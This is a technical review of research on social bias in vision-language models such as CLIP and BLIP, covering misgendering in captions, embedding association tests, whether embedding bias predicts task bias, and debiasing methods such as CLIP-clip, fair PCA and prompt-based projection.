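In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) measured misgendering in six multimodal models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They subtracted the error rate for women from the error rate for men and reported the "reveal rate", the share of captions that mention gender at all. The reveal rate is necessary because a model that writes "person" in 95% of captions can misgender at most 5% of people.

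The gaps were tiny, ranging from −1.69 to 0.19 percentage points on COCO and from −1.68 to 0.84 on a second dataset, DCI. The gap changed direction for three models between the two datasets. Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model from one dataset, but these reversals are too small to support that warning. DCI had 119 test pictures of each gender, so a gap of 0.84 points is a difference of one caption.

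Their pronoun test is more convincing. It shows the model an image of a person at work and compares its probabilities for "his" and "her" as the next word. Phi-3.5-vision's gap was −0.09 points for COCO captions but 13 and 36 points in the two versions of this test. A small gap in captions doesn't mean that a model has no gender bias, because it can write a caption without choosing between "his" and "her".

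The same study confirms that quality scores don't reliably reveal gender bias. Showing the models example captions of only men or only women generally shifted their errors towards misgendering the other group, but BLEU-4 and CLIPScore stayed stable even when the bias changed substantially.

*From Global to Local* still uses LIC, along with the KL divergence of CIDEr, to test whether CLIP's own bias reaches the captions of small multimodal models after training. The paper uses directional bias amplification for answers to questions about pictures, because short answers are easier to count. For models whose training captions are unknown, however, a positive LIC shows only that their captions reveal more than the chosen human ones. Nair and colleagues make this point about LLaVA and two other models not trained on COCO's captions.

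Asking a model to describe an image avoids the refusals that more direct bias tests can trigger. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81–100% of prompts from four bias benchmarks that ask about the people pictured, and GPT-5 refused 49–97%. But descriptions also reflect differences in the background, so they instead attached a face as the user's own photograph and asked for an unrelated story. In all 20 models they tested, the characters' occupations or other traits varied with the user's apparent gender and race. This test reveals bias in how a model treats its users, but not in how it describes people in images, such as whether it would call a female chef a chef.

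Counting words remains the most direct way to answer that question, and it works for any captioner. FACET's labels for role and perceived gender would remove two weaknesses of the ClipCap study. An evaluator could have a model caption FACET's images and report, for each role, how many men and how many women the model described by their job.

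## Whether tests on the embeddings predict bias in tasks

An evaluator has to build a captioning system before testing captions. Comparing a model's embeddings directly takes much less work because it needs no competing labels, search results or captions. The usual method is the embedding association test, which measures how much closer a group's embeddings lie to one set of concepts than to another. This shortcut is useful only if the test's scores predict what the model does in a task, and two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether they do.

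### From reaction times to cosine similarity

The test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings and reproduced the flower result, along with several human biases about race and gender.

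The full test uses two target sets, *X* and *Y* (such as flowers and insects), and two attribute sets, *A* and *B* (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of one item *w* is the difference between its average similarities to the two attribute sets, and the effect size *d* compares the two target sets:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

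$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

Steed and Caliskan adapted this to image embeddings in 2021, with 15 tests that share about 200 pictures, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). CLIP also allows tests that mix images and text, such as comparing faces with words.

A single-category version measures one item at a time:

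$$d(w) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

Suppose a photograph of a face has these similarities to four words:

| Set | Word | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | "joyful" | 0.26 | 0.233 |
| Pleasant | "superb" | 0.24 | 0.231 |
| Unpleasant | "toxic" | 0.22 | 0.229 |
| Unpleasant | "chaos" | 0.20 | 0.227 |

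For model 1, the averages are 0.25 and 0.21, the standard deviation of all four values is 0.022, and *d* is 0.04/0.022, or about 1.79. Model 2's gap is a tenth as large, but its similarities also vary a tenth as much, so its effect size is the same. Both models would rank the four words in the same order. But if a user added a fifth label with a similarity of 0.235, it would rank first in model 2 and third in model 1, a difference the effect size doesn't reflect.

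When the two sets are the same size, the effect size from this formula can't exceed 2. Some studies instead divide by a pooled standard deviation, which measures only the variation within each set, so their effect sizes have no upper limit. A pooled effect size of 3.1 corresponds to about 1.7 on the usual formula, so an evaluator should check which formula a paper used before comparing scores.

### "American" and White faces

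The best-known use of the test on CLIP-type models is by Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*. They adapted psychological experiments showing that people in the United States associate being American with being White. They used pictures from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects were all recruited in the US and stated their own race or ethnicity.

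One test compared the faces with eight "we" words, such as "our" and "familiar", and eight "they" words, such as "other". Three other tests used phrases about traits that Americans consider central to their national identity, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic". Wolfe and Caliskan ran the tests on CLIP and two similar models, SLIP and BLIP. BLIP also has versions that write captions and answer questions. In this table, a positive effect size means a closer association with White faces. The last row shows how much more often BLIP answered "yes" for White people than for each of the other groups when asked whether the person was American.

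| Measure | White against Asian | White against Black | White against Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "we" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, "patriotic" | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| CLIP, "an immigrant to America" | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| CLIP, treats all races equally | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |
| BLIP, "we" words | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| BLIP, "patriotic" | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BLIP, "an immigrant to America" | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 |
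| BLIP's answers | 94 points | 28 points | 36 points |

Most of the results fit the human pattern. However, CLIP placed Black and White faces equally close to the "we" words, and SLIP, which was trained on far fewer images, reversed the result for Latino faces (−0.49) and associated equal treatment with White people. None of the tests used the word "American" by itself, so the title's conclusion depends on accepting these words and traits as substitutes for it.

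BLIP's answers provide a small test of whether its embeddings predict bias in tasks. It called 97% of White people American but only 3% of Asian people. The three embedding tests correctly predicted that White faces would have an advantage over every other group, but they were much worse at predicting its size. Only the "patriotic" test found the largest gap for Asian people, and the "immigrant" test found the smallest gap for them. The comparison isn't exact, because the embeddings came from one version of BLIP and the answers from another that had been trained further to answer questions.

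Wolfe and Caliskan also used CLIP to guide an image generator, which gradually altered each portrait to match "an American person". Black people's skin became up to 35% brighter, but White people's skin became brighter too, by 16%, so some of the change may be unrelated to race.

Other researchers have extended these tests beyond race and gender. In a 2023 study cited in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Janghorbani and de Melo found that CLIP associated pictures representing homosexuality with words like "vulgar" and pictures representing heterosexuality with words like "blissful".

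### What can produce a large effect size

An untrained model can fail an association test. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports that a network with random weights showed significant "biases" in some categories of the image test, and concludes that the intersectional ones are probably false positives. One plausible cause is that the test pictures differ in colour or background as well as in the people they show, and even random weights preserve some of those differences. Running the test on an untrained copy of the model would give evaluators a baseline, much as shuffling does for search results.

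The statistics can also mislead. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the word test systematically overestimates bias, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size based on a few words may not be significant, because the p-value comes from shuffling the items between the two target sets. With hundreds of faces, even a small effect can be significant, as CLIP's effect of −0.22 for "immigrant" was.

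Because *d* is a difference between differences, it does not show the direction of each group's association. A score of 0.5 could mean that one group lies closer to pleasant words and the other to unpleasant ones, or that both lie closer to pleasant words, one more strongly than the other. *ML-EAT* (2024) addresses this by reporting associations at several levels instead of one effect size and p-value.

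*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) applied the word test to CLIP's text embeddings and the picture test to its image embeddings, and found different social biases in each. Testing only the text encoder therefore reveals little about bias in a captioning system like ClipCap, which uses only the image encoder.

Some researchers apply the word test to CLIP's output instead. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, had CLIP label 1,260 pictures of men and women from image searches in nine regions, then measured how close the chosen labels were to male and female words. In the pictures from West Asia and North Africa, CLIP chose "knowledgeable" for 22 men and 2 women, and "modest" was its most common label for women. These counts already show a difference in a real task. The association score also depends on which words CLIP's own text encoder treats as masculine,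 so it could miss a stereotype that appears in the counts but not in the encoder.

### Training data, filtering and 131 models

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues examined what drives these effect sizes. They ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. Every test measured how close its targets were to pleasant or unpleasant words or pictures. The targets were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and pairs of groups defined by race, gender or age.

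The effect size averaged 1.34 for flowers and 1.49 for instruments, but only 0.36 for gender (favouring women), 0.25 for race (favouring White people) and 0.01 for age. The age average is near zero because the models associated older people with pleasant things in pictures but younger people with pleasant things in text.

A regression then related the effect sizes to each model's size, architecture, training dataset and amount of training data. Only the dataset had a significant effect. The coefficients compare each dataset with Conceptual 12M, whose creators replaced people's names with a generic marker. The largest was 0.608, for data selected by a filtering network (DFN), followed by 0.399 for CommonPool, 0.351 for OpenAI's data, 0.333 for LAION and 0.314 for MetaCLIP.

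Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues conclude that filtering data for quality tends to increase social bias. A plausible explanation is that a filter based on CLIP keeps too many stereotyped pairs because CLIP scores them as good matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of the DataComp filter, starts from this hypothesis.

But the regression is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the coefficients suggest, because it pools all 26 tests, and eight of them concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. A dataset that strengthened a model's association between flowers and pleasantness would raise the coefficient, even though that association is harmless. This may have happened, since more accurate models tended to have larger effect sizes on every flower and instrument test in the paper, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, the correlation was significant only when both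 targets and attributes were images (0.35), and for gender it was negative in two of the four combinations of images and text. The regression also uses signed effect sizes, so a model that strongly favoured older people would count as less biased than a neutral one. Separate regressions for the social tests, using the absolute value of *d*, would answer the question more directly.

The "downstream performance" in the title is accuracy on 35 labelling and search tasks. This accuracy doesn't show whether a model with larger effect sizes treats groups less equally in those tasks.

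### Effect sizes and search results

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested whether bias in the embeddings predicts bias in tasks. They used two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2, and six groups that each combined a gender with a race (Asian, Black or White). To get 1,000 faces per group, they blended pairs of portraits from the same group in the Chicago Face Database.

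In one experiment, they calculated a single-category effect size for each of the 1,000 faces of Black women, using the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words in a list of 20,000 that people had rated. They put the words into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". They then used each face as a query, retrieved the 500 most similar sentences from the whole list, and averaged the words' pleasantness ratings. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the 1,000 faces.

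Other experiments searched in the opposite direction, from text to images, or counted how often each group appeared in the results. Across 114 such analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83. These include 42 baseline analyses that didn't measure bias, such as tests of whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Without them, the average is 0.82.

This design nearly guarantees a high correlation, because both scores come from the same list of cosine similarities between a face and a set of sentences. The effect size is high if the 25 pleasant words rank above the 25 unpleasant ones, and the search result is pleasant if pleasant words in general rank near the top. The two scores could still vary somewhat independently, since the top 500 words might mostly be about hair or faces.

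Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the relationship is "not trivial" because it differs between groups. In one text-to-image experiment, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for phrases about White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. They suggest that phrases such as "Asian men" are rarer in the training data, so the model represents them less consistently.

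The differences show that the two scores aren't identical, but the explanation for them is doubtful. In another experiment, which tested whether a phrase about a group retrieves faces from that group, the same model's correlation for White women was only 0.53. How often a phrase appears in the training data can't by itself explain a high correlation in one experiment and a low one in the other. A correlation also falls when scores vary little within a group, even if the underlying link is just as strong. In the experiment with the low scores for men, each search returned 500 images from a collection of only 900, so the choice of phrase could change the average only slightly.

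They also warn that larger models pass on more bias, since the correlations were often higher for the larger CLIP model. In a baseline experiment with pleasant and unpleasant content, for example, the correlation was 0.88 for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller one. But a higher correlation means that the two scores agree more closely, not that the model is more biased. Each correlation compares faces or phrases within one group, so a model could have a correlation of 0.9 and still treat all six groups alike. The effect sizes are more informative about differences between groups. Averaged over two experiments, they were lowest for Black women and highest for Asian women.

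### Ten models after further training

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues tested whether CLIP's bias carries over to a multimodal language model built on it. From 29 public CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the language model Phi-3 through a small network and trained only that network, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions. They used the same data and settings for all ten.

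Before this training, they measured bias using MaxSkew and the gap between groups in how often CLIP ranked an image's own caption among its top five choices. Afterwards, they applied several bias metrics to the new systems' answers and captions. Combining these measures with different protected attributes gave 28 correlations across the ten models, none of them significant. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between bias by ethnicity before training and bias by skin tone afterwards.

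Ramos and colleagues also found that the direction of the gap between groups before training did not predict its direction afterwards. The group for which CLIP worked better before training often lost that advantage.

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. With this few models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 30% of the time. It would detect one of 0.83 about 85% of the time, so a link that strong and general would almost certainly have appeared among the 28 correlations. The strongest of them doesn't suggest a weaker link either, because the largest of 28 independent correlations between unrelated scores would typically be at least as high.

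The choice of models may also have hidden a link. According to Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, the 29 models come from a series trained on different-sized subsets of the same LAION dataset. They differ mainly in architecture, size and amount of training, none of which significantly affected effect sizes in the study of 131 models. The source of the data did have a significant effect in that study, but it hardly varied among the 29. If all ten models learned the same stereotypes from LAION, those stereotypes could affect every caption without producing any correlation across models.

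### How both results can hold

The two studies answer different questions, as the table shows.

| | Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | Images or sentences within one model | Ten models |
| First score | Embedding effect size | Gap in finding captions, or MaxSkew |
| Second score | Content of the top 500 results | Bias in answers and captions |
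| Training between the scores | None | A network connecting CLIP to Phi-3 |
| Correlation | 0.83 on average | 0.61 at most, none significant |

Within one model, a face whose embedding is closer to unpleasant words will retrieve more of them. Even if this is true of all ten models, it may not predict which model will write the most biased captions. Neither study compared embedding effect sizes with bias in a trained system, since Ramos and colleagues measured CLIP's initial bias through search.

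They explain their result by convergence. Because the language model is frozen, every connecting network has to translate CLIP's output into the same space, so the ten models end up with similar representations and similar biases. To check this, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of images in PHASE for each model, then compared the resulting lists between models. The average similarity between lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

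This supports convergence but doesn't prove it. Cosine similarity between two lists can rise when all their numbers increase, even if the lists differ as much as before. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The cosine similarity between these lists is 0.76. If training adds 0.5 to every number, it rises to 0.96, although the two models still give their highest scores to different pairs. The connecting networks might therefore have moved all images closer together without making the models' patterns of similarity more alike. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them would distinguish this from convergence.

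Even real convergence would not show that bias in CLIP is harmless. The ten models' bias scores differed even though their average similarity was 0.940, so models that are similar overall can still differ in how they treat particular groups. Convergence also depends on the design, because training the language model as well, as in one version of ClipCap, removes the fixed target that the explanation relies on.

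### Rankings that change with the pictures

A model may also have no stable level of bias to carry over into tasks. Ramos and colleagues grouped the PHASE images by their embeddings and found five clusters common to all 29 models: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. They ranked the models by bias in each cluster and compared each ranking with the ranking for the whole collection.

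| Cluster | Correlation with overall ranking, gender | Correlation with overall ranking, skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Some of this instability is probably noise, because a cluster could contain as few as 100 images, where a few missed captions can change the gap between men and women. Repeating the ranking on random subsets of the same size would show how much of it is noise. Either way, these results give little support for choosing a model by its overall score and then using it on one kind of picture.

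### Earlier results from language models

Researchers who study text had already found that bias scores from a model's representations poorly predict its bias after further training. In 2022, Cao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between bias in language models' representations and bias in supervised tasks. The same year, Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias before fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards, and that the fine-tuning data had much more influence. In 2023, Cabello and colleagues found no consistent relationship between bias before and after fine-tuning in models that combine vision and language.

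All these studies trained the models further, as Ramos and colleagues did, whereas Ghate and colleagues ran their search experiments on unchanged models. This pattern suggests that embedding tests help predict bias in labelling and search, but not in systems trained on top of the embeddings. But for labelling and search, an evaluator can usually run the task itself with the same images and texts, and the result needs less interpretation.

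Further training doesn't always erase the original bias. Ramos and colleagues describe experiments on vision models in which Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that the original model's bias affected the final one when the fine-tuning data was scarce or itself biased. A developer who adapts CLIP with a few thousand pictures may therefore be more likely to inherit its bias than one who uses half a million captions. A clearer test of transfer would start with CLIP models trained on different datasets, such as Conceptual 12M and DFN, and connect each to the same language model several times, with small and large amounts of data. The repeated runs would show how much the bias scores vary by chance, which a comparison of ten single models can't.

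## How debiasing methods alter CLIP

Retraining CLIP is too expensive for most developers, so debiasing methods generally keep its trained weights and change the encoders' inputs or outputs. The labels a method needs and the fairness criterion it can meet depend largely on where it makes this change.

### Deleting dimensions

CLIP-clip, which Wang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for imbalanced image searches, deletes the dimensions that reveal most about gender. For each dimension $V_i$ of the image embeddings, a program estimates its mutual information with the gender label *g*:

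$$I(V_i; g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(V_i, g)\,\|\,P(V_i)\,P(g)\bigr)$$

The mutual information between a dimension and gender is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent, so it is 0 for a dimension that reveals nothing about gender. The program deletes the *m* dimensions with the highest mutual information from every image embedding. It also deletes them from every text embedding, because cosine similarity needs vectors with the same number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues deleted 100 of about 500 dimensions.

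CLIP-clip needs gender labels for the images it uses to rank the dimensions, but not for images it processes later. Wang and colleagues took these labels from words like "man" and "woman" in human-written captions. Ali and colleagues extended the method to race, but they use *m* for the number of dimensions kept rather than the number removed. A small *m* therefore means heavy debiasing in their paper and light debiasing in the original.

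Ranking dimensions one at a time can miss information spread over several. Suppose one dimension records a photograph's brightness, and another records brightness plus a small fixed amount for women. Brightness varies so much that neither dimension alone predicts gender well, so a method that ranks them separately could keep both, even though subtracting one from the other reveals gender exactly. Deleting the same dimensions from the text embeddings is also questionable, because the image and text encoders have different biases. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found a significant association between gender and science in text embeddings but not in image embeddings.

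*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces DebiasLens, which first rewrites the embedding so that its dimensions are easier to interpret. It does this by attaching a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of an encoder. This small network turns the layer's output into a list eight times as long, in which most numbers are 0, and then rebuilds the output from that list. Ideally, each position in the list (a "neuron") responds to one recognisable thing. Training needs face images or captions, but no group labels.

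The next step does need labels. A neuron becomes a candidate for a group if it is active in at least 90% of that group's samples and in less than 90% of every other group's. DebiasLens picks the candidate with the highest average activity in the group, sets it to 0, rebuilds the output and blends it with the original. A developer can examine what activates a neuron before switching it off, which is harder with CLIP's own dimensions. But the selection rule is loose, because a neuron active in 91% of samples of women and 89% of samples of men counts as specific to women even though it barely separates the two groups. Ranking candidates by the difference in activity between groups would be safer.

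If either method removed all gender information, every search would select the same percentage of the men in a collection as of the women, which is the independence criterion. Wang and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of men and women in the results, but their method would produce that only in a balanced collection. If the collection had 700 men and 300 women, 100 results would include about 70 men.

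### Removing the difference between group averages

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) adds a constraint to hide the group, requiring every linear function of the compressed embedding to be uncorrelated with it. The constraint covers only linear functions because the ideal, that no function can predict the group, may not be achievable with any linear projection.

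Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image *i*, $z_i$ its group (0 or 1) and $\bar z$ the average of the $z_i$. The columns of *U* are the *k* directions to keep. Fair PCA solves

$$\max_{U^\top U=I}\ \sum_i \|U^\top x_i\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,U^\top x_i = 0$$

If the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ images, *n* in total, and average embeddings $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the sum in the constraint equals

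$$\frac{n_0 n_1}{n}\,U^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The constraint therefore holds exactly when the two groups have the same average after projection. Here is an example with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Person | Embedding | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (5, 1) | 4 |
| Woman B | (1, 5) | −4 |
| Man A | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Man B | (0, 2) | −2 |

The women average (3, 3) and the men (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 2). The only direction fair PCA can keep is at right angles to this difference, which means subtracting the second number from the first. Both groups then average 0. Deleting one dimension, as CLIP-clip does, would leave the groups with different averages, because the remaining number still averages 3 for women and 1 for men.

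With real embeddings, fair PCA removes one direction out of hundreds and keeps those with the most variance among the rest. It needs a group label for each image in the fitting set. For FairFace's seven racial categories, it removes up to six directions, and adding gender raises the maximum to seven. This makes the average embedding the same for men and women and the same across races, but the average for Black women could still differ unless the developer treats each combination of race and gender as a separate group.

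### Equal averages and unequal results

Equal averages do not guarantee demographic parity. In the example, if a rule applies a label to every score above 3, one of the two women receives the label and neither man does, which gives a DDP of 0.5. Searches for the highest and lowest scores both return a woman, because the women's scores are more spread out. Search results come from the extremes of a distribution, so a group with a wider spread can dominate them even when the averages match.

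*LEACE* (2023) proves that when all groups have the same average embedding, no linear predictor can guess the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. The paper lists statistical parity of linear classifiers as an equivalent condition, but for a continuous score this means that groups have equal average scores, not that they exceed a threshold at equal rates. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of each projected image embedding, and this non-linear step can bring back a difference between groups.

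Kleindessner and colleagues prove that matching the averages hides group membership completely if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, or spread in every direction. For other data, they offer a variant that also tries to match the spread by keeping only the directions in which the groups' covariances differ least. This variant can't help in the example because only one direction is left.

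A non-linear rule can still identify everyone in the example by ignoring the sign, because every score of size 4 belongs to a woman and every score of size 2 to a man. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in real embeddings in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They used the LEACE eraser, which also equalises group averages but changes the embeddings as little as possible. After erasing one CelebA attribute at a time, they trained classifiers to recover it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, linear classifiers scored about 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. The study tested four encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, but the CLIP vectors came from just before the final step into the space shared with text.

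### A conflict with equal opportunity

Equalising two groups' average scores can create a difference between people with the same true label. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men wear glasses, and an accurate model's "glasses" score averages 1 for people who wear them and 0 for everyone else. The average is then 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men. A debiasing method could equalise these averages by subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score, but women with glasses would then average 0.8, while men with glasses would still average 1. As a result, the model might miss glasses on women more often.

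He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the label and the group are associated. If a linear score has the same overall average for each group, it cannot both carry information about the label and have equal group averages within each true label. Fair PCA in its usual form aims at demographic parity, so it can work against equal opportunity.

Kleindessner and colleagues target equal opportunity instead by fitting the projection only on images that the label correctly describes. They target equalized odds, which also covers false positives, by removing group differences both among the images the label describes and among those it doesn't. Both versions need true labels and group labels for the fitting images, and a developer has to refit them for each task. They warn that every combination of label and group needs enough images, because the method estimates a separate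 direction for each label.

### Finding directions from prompts

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, avoid labelled images by asking CLIP's text encoder what gender looks like. They encode prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put the embeddings into the columns of a matrix *A*, and remove every direction those columns span:

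$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

The developer multiplies each text embedding by this matrix and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. The removed directions then contribute nothing to the dot product of the text and image embeddings, because a direction contributes only if both vectors have a component along it.

A few prompts give only a rough estimate of what to remove, so Chuang and colleagues add a correction. They collect *N* pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and its female counterpart. Subtracting one embedding from the other in each pair gives the columns of a matrix *D*, and the corrected matrix is

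$$P^* = P_0\Bigl(I+\frac{\lambda}{N}\,D D^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The second factor shrinks the directions in which paired prompts differ, and a larger λ shrinks them more. The method needs no images, labels or training.

The matrix $P_0$ removes too much because it deletes what the "male" and "female" prompts share as well as how they differ. In two dimensions, two such prompts would usually span the whole plane, so $P_0$ would delete everything. Lian, Hu and colleagues make this objection in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (March 2026) and remove only the differences between groups.

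For the query "a photo of a doctor", this method uses a language model to write several versions for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". The average embedding of a group's versions is that group's prototype, and the differences between prototypes define the directions to weaken. Groups can also combine attributes, such as gender and skin tone. Like the earlier method, it needs no labelled images or training, but it alters both text and image embeddings.

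The formula of Lian and colleagues also removes only part of the attribute. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 along the attribute directions and a perpendicular component of length 0.8. Removing the attribute completely would leave a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.80. The formula instead keeps 40% of the attribute component, which gives a similarity of 0.92. It chooses this percentage so that the fraction of the attribute component that remains equals the drop in similarity divided by the drop that complete removal would cause (here, 0.08/0.20 = 40%).

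Solving the formula for other embeddings shows that it always keeps between 38% and 50% of the component. When both the text and the image go through it, the two reductions multiply, so the attribute's contribution to their dot product falls to between 15% and 25% of its original size. The "utility guarantee" in the title limits how far the embeddings and their similarities can move, but Lian and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly guarantee accuracy.

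Both methods make a query about equally close to "male doctor" and "female doctor", and exactly equally close if removal is complete. This makes the text neutral, but photographs of men and women may still score differently on average. Let *t* be the altered query, *d* the difference between the two gendered texts, and δ the difference between the average image embeddings of men and women. The methods are designed to make $t\cdot d=0$, while equal average scores require $t\cdot\delta=0$. The first implies the second if *d* and δ point in the same direction, but they may not, because photographs of men and women can also differ in clothing, pose or background. Fair PCA uses labelled images to measure δ directly.

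### Training tokens or an extra layer

Berg and colleagues train a pair of artificial tokens that are put in front of each query, while keeping the encoders fixed. A second network, the adversary, predicts the gender of the person in a photograph from the similarity scores between the photograph and a set of queries such as "a photo of a good person". Training adjusts the tokens to make these predictions less accurate.

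The tokens could stop the adversary from predicting gender by giving every photograph the same score, so Berg and colleagues add CLIP's contrastive loss, which rewards matching ordinary images with their captions. Training therefore needs both faces with gender labels and general image-text pairs. If no adversary could predict gender from the scores, they would be independent of gender, without even the non-linear traces that fair PCA leaves. In practice, training targets only the gender information that this adversary can find in scores for the ten training concepts, and the image embeddings still contain all the information they did before.

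*SANER* reviews two adversarial methods that alter embeddings directly. One trains a layer that subtracts gender information from image embeddings. The other alters both image and text embeddings, and it needs true labels as well as group labels because it is meant to preserve the information that predicts the true label.

The method proposed in *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses captions and lists of gendered words instead of group labels. A program turns a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" into a neutral version with "person" and specific versions with "woman" and "man". A small trainable layer then adds a correction to the neutral text's embedding. Training lowers the standard deviation of this corrected embedding's cosine similarities to the "woman" and "man" versions, so that the neutral text ends up equally close to both.

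A projection that removes gender from every text also weakens the difference between "female doctor" and "male doctor", even when the user asked for one of them. SANER instead trains for neutrality only on gender-neutral texts. Two other losses, computed on the original captions, keep embeddings near their starting values and images matched with their texts, so the layer learns to preserve explicit gender terms such as "woman". The training formula adds the layer's output to the original embedding. The paper's description of inference omits this step, but a reimplementation should include it.

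SANER makes queries neutral but does not change image embeddings. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* attributes a loss of accuracy to such one-sided changes, because they move texts away from images that used to match them. Its method trains a module to estimate the gender-related part of each image and text embedding, then subtracts that part.

One loss makes the estimates for a matching image and text similar. It compares them through their similarities to thousands of recent embeddings, which avoids forcing the two estimates to be identical. Another loss swaps "male" and "female" in the text and trains the model to rank images alike for both versions after the subtraction. The method needs images paired with texts that name each person's group. The goal is independence, but the training makes the two gendered texts interchangeable, so an explicit request for a woman may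 lose its effect.

### Changing the query or rebalancing the results

The simplest method leaves CLIP unchanged. To find ten pictures of doctors, Ali and colleagues take the top five results from a search for female doctors and the top five from a search for male doctors. This requires no labels or training. It is designed to meet the diversity criterion, but it sacrifices independence when the groups differ in size.

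Equal numbers also depend on CLIP classifying gender correctly. If CLIP misclassifies long-haired men as women, some of them will appear in the "female" half. If the collection has only three female doctors, the rest of that half will be women in other jobs or male doctors. The method doesn't apply directly to classification, which has no lists to merge.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (July 2026) adds a step to check whether a query needs debiasing. The method finds the image most similar to the query and compares that similarity with the image's average similarity to a set of group descriptions. If the query's similarity exceeds the average by less than 0.02, the method treats the query as sensitive.

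For a sensitive query, the method takes roughly the top thousand images and estimates each person's group by comparing the image with the average embedding of each group in a labelled dataset. It then rewards images of under-represented groups and penalises images of over-represented ones. With two groups, if 80% of the candidates look like men, each clear image of a man gets a penalty proportional to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and each clear image of a woman gets a bonus of the same size. A few training steps adjust the text encoder using these bonuses and penalties, and the method restores the original weights before the next query.

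This method aims for equal shares, so it also serves diversity. But it balances about a thousand images, nearly the same number that MaxSkew@1000 scores, and the first page could still be uneven. The sensitivity test averages over groups, so it can't distinguish an image that strongly resembles one group from one that moderately resembles all of them. A single image also can't show whether the results are skewed.

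A separate reward encourages agreement with CLIP ViT-L/14 for every query. When the model under test is smaller, the method partly trains it to imitate a larger model, so any gain in accuracy may not come from selective debiasing.

### What each method needs and aims for

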